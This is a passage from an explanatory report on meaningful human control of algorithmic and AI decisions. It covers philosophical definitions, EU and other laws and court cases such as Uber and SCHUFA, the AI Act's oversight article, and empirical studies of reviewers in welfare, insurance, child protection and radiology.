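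Changing a machine's surroundings can also bring it under control. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might meet the tracking condition on a road where it has a separate lane. For weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that careful planning could in principle replace an operator at the moment of attack, but they doubted that it would be enough in practice. Before launching the weapon, a general would have to understand its software, the battlefield, the chance of enemy tampering and the training of the staff.

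A system can be under meaningful human control in this sense and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians, because an unlawful attack suits her plans, has meaningful control over it, which is why she is guilty.

### Conditions for engineers and overseers

Tracking and tracing tell an engineer what to achieve, but not what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore proposed four properties that a design team could work on:

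1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out the situations in which it may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and it stays within those limits.
2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, of their roles and of each other's limits.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone making a morally important decision about the system knows that they are responsible for it, and anyone investigating an outcome can readily find the human decisions that led to it.

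The third property can be written as an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The clerk is responsible for 400 decisions and has authority over all of them, but she can judge only about 40, so the inequality fails at the second step, where her authority exceeds her ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a similar example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but just signs off on an AI's recommendations. The office could restore the balance by reducing the clerk's authority and responsibility to match her ability, or by giving her more time, but only more time would help the cleaner.

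Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, looked at the overseer instead of the whole system. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms here, and assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. In their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if the person has:

- **Causal power:** enough power to make a real difference to the system or its effects, especially to the risk.
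- **Epistemic access:** sufficient knowledge of their decision situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the ability to decide on any course of action open to them and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** intentions that suit the role.

A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option" and gives the overseer no causal power. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be so dull that no normal person could stay focused, in which case the overseer lacks self-control. A racist who oversees university admissions may meet the other three conditions and use the position to do harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to prevent this, though a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely.

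The first three conditions are also Sterz and colleagues' definition of moral responsibility. This gives them a short formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The clerk has causal power, and we can suppose she means well. She lacks epistemic access to most of the files, and signing hundreds of similar letters may wear down her self-control. By this formula she is not morally responsible for the cleaner's refusal, although her name is on it.

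Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this easy to find out. The duty to check could weaken the clerk's excuse. If she has known for months that 72 seconds is too short and has told nobody, she may share the responsibility.

### Verdicts on the clerk

| Definition | What the office has | What it lacks | What could change the verdict |
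|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | A human action for each decision, and someone formally accountable | Adequate information about each claim | Fewer claims for each clerk, with the reasons for each draft |
| Horowitz and Scharre | A person with the authority to decide | Informed decisions, testing and training | Teaching her when the scores mislead, and time for doubtful claims |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | A person who could override the model | Tracking, and also tracing unless somebody understands the flaw and accepts responsibility | Decisions that follow eligibility, and an informed person who answers for them |
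| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | A signature that links each refusal to a person | Ability to match her authority, and limits on which claims the model may handle | Sending claims with irregular pay to staff who have time to read them |
| Sterz and colleagues | Causal power and fitting intentions | Epistemic access, and probably self-control | Time, explanations and a less monotonous job |

Under every definition, the clerk's oversight of the cleaner's claim is inadequate. The definitions agree partly because of how the case is set up. If the 400 decisions were simple renewals and the one fact that mattered was on her screen, 72 seconds each might be enough, so the number of decisions she signs does not by itself show whether her oversight is adequate.

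The definitions differ more once the office repairs the model. Suppose its drafts now match applicants' eligibility almost perfectly, an informed director answers for them, and the clerk still signs without reading. The system could then meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for control, but the clerk would still be ineffective by Sterz and colleagues' definition. That may be acceptable, and Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, since giving a machine more independence can make it safer. But if the benefit rules change and the model starts making mistakes again, the clerk will not notice, so the office cannot rely on her as a second line of defence.

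The weapons experts had a similar disagreement. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who value meaningful human control as a way to comply with the laws of war from people who want it as an extra requirement, even for a weapon that could obey every existing law. The first group would not object to the repaired office if its decisions were lawful, while the second would still want to know who had decided about the cleaner.

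### Whose reasons count

Suppose the minister who bought the scoring model mainly wanted to cut spending and did not mind if some eligible people lost their money. A model that refuses doubtful claims tracks his reasons very well. The cleaner and the parliament that passed the benefit law have different reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons a system should track. They reply that control was never meant to guarantee good behaviour, and that choosing the relevant reasons is a moral question that a definition can't settle. Their reply is consistent, but it means two people can agree on every fact about the office and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

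The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that the word "reason" is also ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Several writers had explained tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, as does the theory of responsibility it is based on. A drug addict acts on his own desire, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

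On this reading, the cleaner's eligibility counts in favour of paying him, so the office fails the condition however well it serves the minister. But the reading has a problem if, as classical utilitarians believe, moral reasons are the same for everyone. The cleaner's eligibility is then equally a reason for the clerk, the minister and the developers, so tracking it can't show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to solve this by leaving responsibility entirely to the tracing condition.

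That seems the best solution, but it creates another problem. The commander who ordered the unlawful attack had control partly because the weapon followed her own bad reasons. If only good reasons count, her weapon fails the tracking condition, and she no longer has meaningful control of it. She would still be guilty because the attack traces back to her, so guilt would no longer depend on meaningful control, which was supposed to explain it.

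### Vagueness and measurement

Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, supports a requirement of meaningful human control but calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" until someone refines it, and proposes a three-factor test. Horowitz and Scharre gave a similar warning in 2015, that leaving the phrase undefined could make the argument about autonomous weapons seem settled when people still disagreed about what "meaningful" meant.

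Later definitions also contain vague words, such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say this is intentional. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a program that recommends university applicants might only need to be able to disregard its advice. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. Their reasoning is a good defence of a general definition, but an office can't plan its staffing around the word "sufficient". Somebody has to decide whether a clerk needs 72 seconds or 12 minutes, and an office that decides for itself has a financial reason to choose the shorter time. The same problem affects the legal tests of human involvement.

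Calvert (2025) writes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that interpretations of the term have so far diverged more than they have converged. Some researchers have tried to quantify meaningful human control. For automated driving, Calvert and others developed a method that scores how much meaningful control each person connected with the vehicle can exert. Such scores can help compare two designs, but somebody still has to decide what score is high enough.

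Tracking is harder to measure because it concerns what would have happened if the reasons had been different. An office could test part of this by taking 100 old files, changing only the fact that decides eligibility, and counting how many decisions changed. The clerk would have to process the files at her normal speed, without knowing which had been altered. The test would cover only the reasons someone had thought to vary, so it could miss the cleaner's problem if nobody had thought of irregular pay.

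### Whether control and responsibility can come apart

All five definitions connect control with responsibility or accountability, and Sterz and colleagues make responsibility part of effectiveness. People's sense of responsibility also seems to depend partly on having a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. The finding is about how participants saw their part in the crash, not whether it would have been fair to blame them. The director who set the quota, for example, might feel no responsibility and still deserve most of the blame.

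In some areas, the law already applies strict liability, under which people may have to pay for harm that they did not intend and could not have foreseen. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a moral counterpart for AI agents. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose the time that the agent was meant to save.

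They therefore have her exercise much of her control before the agent starts. She writes a "normative agenda" of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. They intend the agenda to capture what they call *distal* reasons, such as her commitment to keeping unpublished work confidential. *Proximal* reasons are closer to a single act, such as her intention to send a particular reply. An agent could send exactly the replies she asked for and still reveal a colleague's results.

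In return, she must answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. She owes the people affected an explanation. In the benefits office, the same principle would require whoever introduced the model to answer to the cleaner, even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

Requiring that somebody always answer for a harm narrows the responsibility gap, but it gives that person no more power to prevent the harm. Who has to answer can also depend on luck. If two researchers wrote equally careful agendas and only one of their agents leaked a secret, only that agent's researcher would have to explain a leak.

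## Laws that require a human reviewer, 1995 to 2026

European law has protected people from some fully automated decisions since 1995, almost two decades before campaigners began calling for meaningful human control of weapons. The protection does not apply when a human takes part in the decision, so regulators and courts have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as fully automated.

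### The word "solely"

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions significantly affected them and evaluated such things as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. In 1992, while revising its proposal for the directive, the European Commission had warned that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight, a problem known as automation bias. But a person who gives the result too much weight still takes part in the decision, so the word "solely" could exclude such cases from Article 15.

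Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive in 2018, still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

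Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply at all to a decision if a human takes part before it is made. The article also requires, as a safeguard, that a human step in after a decision if the person affected asks.

Under guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in February 2018, a decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human is involved. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, summarises their standard: the human's part must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines add that an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". Their example is an employee who routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result. This fairly describes the benefits clerk from the discussion of definitions, who signs every refusal after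 72 seconds, so her signature should not deprive the cleaner of his rights under the article.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The guidelines did not explain how to prove that a reviewer had influence. This question became the central issue when four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber described a two-stage process. Software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's findings. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this defence in March 2021.

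On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown the human review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the translation of Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team in Kraków, Poland, had spoken to a driver after a fraud warning before deciding whether to close the account. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible.

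The three drivers were entitled to an explanation of the decisions. Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. In a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. The lower court had already ordered Ola to explain one fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. Both companies argued on appeal that their methods were trade secrets, but the court held that this could not justify withholding everything.

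Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 the District Court found that it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, for failing to explain the dismissal of two drivers, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

The appeal court was right to make Uber prove what its reviewers had done, because drivers cannot see what happens inside the company. A written protocol shows only what employees were supposed to do. An interview gives the driver a chance to speak, but it is also weak evidence, because a company could interview every driver for five minutes and never change a decision. Records of which fraud warnings the team had dismissed, and why, would have been more convincing.

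Metikoš also objects to the court limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, which left the fourth driver without one. Someone whose case a human has looked at briefly may therefore learn less about the algorithm than someone whose case no human has seen. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

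Adding a human reviewer is sometimes impractical. In 2026 the foundation WIE International began a class action for Uber drivers in seven countries. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement. Economists commissioned by the foundation provisionally estimated that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch data set had come to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The court has not yet tested these claims. Nobody could approve every fare by hand, so if Article 22 covers fares, Uber will need to qualify for an exception, such as the one for automation that is necessary for a contract.

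### The SCHUFA score

Uber employed the reviewers and owned the software, whereas in the SCHUFA case one company produced the score and another employed the people who acted on it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. A woman whom the court called OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase the data she believed were wrong. It told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lender had made the decision.

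On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges ruled this way mainly because companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. The remaining question was whether a German statute on credit scoring provided an exception, and the German court seriously doubted that it did.

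A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court of Justice's ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the score, or they may be reading each file carefully and finding 97 bad risks, as we'd expect if the score is accurate. The Court did not have to decide between these explanations, because the question it received already assumed that the lender relied strongly on the score. A court that has to decide could compare applicants with similar files but different scores. If the bank's decisions follow the scores, the staff are adding little.

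### Article 14 of the AI Act

While the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system that helps to make it. The Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. It divides the work of oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

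The July 2026 amendment to the Act left all five paragraphs of Article 14 unchanged, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

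Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The clerk's job shows what each point could mean:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | Know that irregular pay causes false alarms |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that she may trust the score too readily |
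| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a high score does and doesn't establish |
| 4(d) | Decline to use the system, or override its output | Pay the cleaner despite the draft refusal |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the model if wrongful refusals are piling up |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd on camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not bind the police and border guards who have some of the most obvious uses for the technology. A second checker also adds less protection than it seems if both people start from the computer's suggested match. In Skitka's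 flight-simulator experiment, a second crew member did not reduce errors, although the Act's requirement of separate checks might help.

None of the clauses mentions time, which the clerk lacks most. The deployer sets her quota. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to create a risk of the kind the Act covers, and keep automatic logs for at least six months. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

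### The warning about automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14, in clause 4(b), is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticize it for placing the duty only on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the reviewer's tiredness, workload and the consequences of disagreeing with the machine depend largely on the deployer. They argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes of the bias.

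Providers may also treat the clause as a duty to display a warning. That would probably achieve little, since printed reminders had no effect in Skitka's experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier think that Article 14 requires measures that work, because it calls for *effective* oversight. Their reading is sensible, but they also caution that a provider anxious to comply could design a system that constantly warns that it may be wrong. Overseers might then reject correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people whose cases they get wrong.

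The clause will be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision does not show that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions in which overseers work, including the time stamps on their decisions. In the benefits office, the logs would contain hundreds of decisions a day, about a minute apart.

Often there is also no agreed right answer by which to judge the overseer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment system whose provider treats selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test by one candidate. An overseer who approves the list may have deferred to the system, or may have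 looked at the applications and reasonably concluded that the selection was fair.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for hiring, credit, benefits and similar uses on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before that deadline and moved it to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

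Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 14 may never apply to a recruitment program that an employer buys in November 2027 and never substantially alters. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so the benefits office could have until then to fix its model.

The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This duty is separate from the requirement to assign competent, trained overseers to high-risk systems.

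### Changes to Article 22, and the British alternative

The July 2026 amendment did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. It was part of a package that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A separate proposal in that package recast Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions as a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also specified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision, which would make the contract exception much easier to use.

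Britain, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has already gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by computer alone if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

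The British approach moves most of the human work from before the decision to after it. This could help the cleaner, because if the office stopped asking its clerk for 400 signatures a day, she could spend those eight hours reading 40 contested files properly. But only claimants who complain would benefit, and someone who has just lost their income may not know they can complain, or may assume the computer was right. The approach suits mistakes that people notice and that an office can reverse quickly, but it is much less suitable where a delay of a few weeks means eviction.

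### California's rule for doctors

California took a narrower approach in 2024 with Senate Bill 1120, which covers health insurers' decisions about whether treatment is medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, and that person must be competent in the clinical issues involved. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it.

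The law does not prohibit a computer from approving care. If a tool can safely approve 900 of 1,000 requests, doctors need to examine only the other 100 and can spend ten times as long on each. One drawback is that nobody checks the approvals, although the insurer bears most of the cost if they are too generous. Another is that doctors see only the requests the tool did not approve, and may come to assume that most of them deserve refusal.

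Requiring a doctor to review claims was not enough by itself. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A licensed professional had signed those refusals, so California's list of what the reviewer must consider matters more than its requirement that the reviewer be licensed. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a regulator would still have to find out whether the doctor had read the file.

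### What a signature can gain

Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a month. Reviewing each one for 12 minutes would take 2,000 hours, while signing each one after ten seconds would take about 28 hours. If a signature frees the company from a prohibition and from having to explain its algorithm, the company has a strong reason to pay for only the 28 hours and present the signatures as oversight.

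The Amsterdam court made token human review less attractive by requiring evidence of what the reviewers did. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a company can't avoid the rules just because a bank signs off on the final decision. But a company that can show some genuine human involvement still escapes Article 22, so the incentive to add a reviewer remains. Companies in Britain have less reason to add one because full automation is usually lawful, but they can still avoid the new safeguards if the review is meaningful. The effect of these rules will depend largely on how strictly courts and ministers interpret "meaningful".

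The AI Act reverses the incentive in most cases. A recruitment system is high-risk whether or not a manager signs its recommendations, so the signature does not exempt the company. Laux and Ruschemeier identify an exception. A provider can declare that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". No official checks this declaration first, and people may still over-rely on a system meant only to support them. But the Act always treats a system in its high-risk categories as high-risk if it profiles individuals, so the benefits office's scoring model could not use this exemption.

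A deployer that accepts the duty may still try to meet it with little effort. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), compliance tests are likely to range from simple checklists to demanding experiments that measure whether oversight works. The clerk would pass most checklists because she is a named reviewer with a job title and a button that changes the decision.

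Passing such a checklist would not settle the question under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider and deployer could both meet their oversight duties under the AI Act and still produce an automated decision under Article 22, because the test in the SCHUFA judgment is what determined the outcome. If the cleaner sued, the office could show that it had trained the clerk, warned her about automation bias and let her override the model, but the court could still ask whether the score had determined the outcome of his claim.

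## What human reviewers of algorithmic advice did, 2010s to 2026

A court that has to decide whether a score determined an outcome needs evidence of how the reviewer behaved. Researchers and journalists have gathered such evidence from job centres, insurers, child-protection hotlines and hospitals. It usually includes the *override rate*, the share of the machine's outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. A low override rate can mean either a careless reviewer or a good machine. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, is therefore a better measure of a human check, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

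### Reviewers who rarely disagreed

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a points system to sort unemployed people into three groups. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the German internet research institute HIIG, describes a program that gave up to eight points for each of 24 facts about a person, such as age, disability and length of unemployment. Some facts came from an interview in which the questions sounded open but the clerk had to choose each answer from a list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The total placed about 2 per cent of people in the first group, who needed little help, and 65 per cent in the second, who got the most. The remaining 33 per cent had serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice the job centres offered them little.

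The profile was meant as advice, and clerks could reject it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision, and they could blame the computer if they had accepted its profile.

Probably fewer than 99 per cent of the profiles were right, since Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 80 per cent of local job centres wanted it changed. But the override rate may understate the clerks' influence. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected, while others treated the computer's decision as final. Clerks could change a profile without overriding it by choosing a different answer from the list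 of 22. The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided what data the system used.

Doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to a ProPublica report based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna's system, called PxDx, compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, and one doctor denied 121,000 of them. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

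Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented PxDx, which it described as simple matching software and not AI. Cigna said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically paid the vast majority of the claims it reviewed this way. It said PxDx denials made up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. According to Cigna, the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care, and most patients whose claims were denied owed nothing extra. The reply did not give a different figure for how long the doctors spent.

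Cigna's points are relevant to how much harm PxDx did, but they don't show that the doctors checked anything. Comparing two codes doesn't require a doctor, so there is a case for automating that step openly. But a code can omit the fact that matters. ProPublica describes Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency, although getting such a record would normally require a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

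Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025 a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue but found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Both sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, when they asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). At that time the trial was scheduled for November 2027, so no court had decided whether the 1.2-second reviews were lawful.

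### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia removed most of its caseworkers' checks on welfare debts. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people reported while on benefits with their tax records. When the two differed, a caseworker would investigate and could ask the employer for payslips before deciding that the person owed money. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015 and went online in 2016, the person had to explain the difference. If they could not produce the evidence, the system spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

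A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed. Her payslips would show that she earned nothing in those months. The benefits office's model was wrong about the cleaner because his hours were also irregular.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A federal judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 the royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

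A caseworker told to average the income would have calculated the same false debt, so bringing back caseworkers would not have been enough. The old check protected people because somebody looked at the payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do that checking themselves, and some had to find records from jobs they had left years before.

### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides the best evidence that reviewers can catch a computer's mistakes in real work. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a program that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. The score reflected the risk that a child would later be named in another report or need to be taken from home.

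A technical fault then caused the program to calculate some scores from wrong data, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately giving screeners false information about children at risk.

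The screeners paid attention to the program but did not follow it blindly. Among cases that the correct score would have marked for mandatory investigation, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58 per cent before the program to 71 per cent after it was introduced. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the score was too low, and around 30 per cent otherwise. Their suspicions were often right. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores in this range had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

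The screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. If the program marked a case for mandatory investigation, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Screeners still dropped 34 per cent of all such cases, and 43 per cent of those the program had marked by mistake. The second figure is only modestly higher, so much of this disagreement was not a response to the program's mistakes. It was not necessarily wrong, since the screeners also had to consider things the score did not measure.

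De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did well. The screeners still had the call and the county's records, so they could find the history that the program had lost, and they had time to look. They had also learned the job before the program existed. The study could not show whether people who had always worked with a score would do as well, which is a question for research on deskilling.

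One limit of these results is that most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, so many of the mistakes were small. The corrected score is also only a prediction, and a screener who disagreed with it may have been right. The social workers' decisions are therefore important evidence, but they cover only the families the screeners chose to have investigated.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

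Allegheny's screeners could consult information the program had missed, whereas a radiologist usually looks at the same image as the AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

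The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by radiologists' experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 per cent among the moderately experienced, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced.

These drops overstate the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because the higher figures come from mammograms with a correct suggestion, which may itself have helped. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Still, the experiment shows that doctors followed bad advice despite their expertise and a clear view of the evidence.

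A later study suggests one way this happens. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI failed to mark them. Eye-tracking showed that the radiologists looked at these images less. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had also missed events that their computer aid did not announce. Both groups seem to have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that they did not need to look.

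Experts may resist false alarms more easily than less experienced people do. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the falsely marked scans as clear without the AI, but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as clear in both cases. But each group made only 30 such readings with the AI, too few to show that experts are immune.

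Deference is only one reason trainees change their minds after seeing AI output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings of mammograms. When they changed the rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. The AI could therefore make doctors surer of a diagnosis without their looking at the image again.

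### When a person improves on the machine

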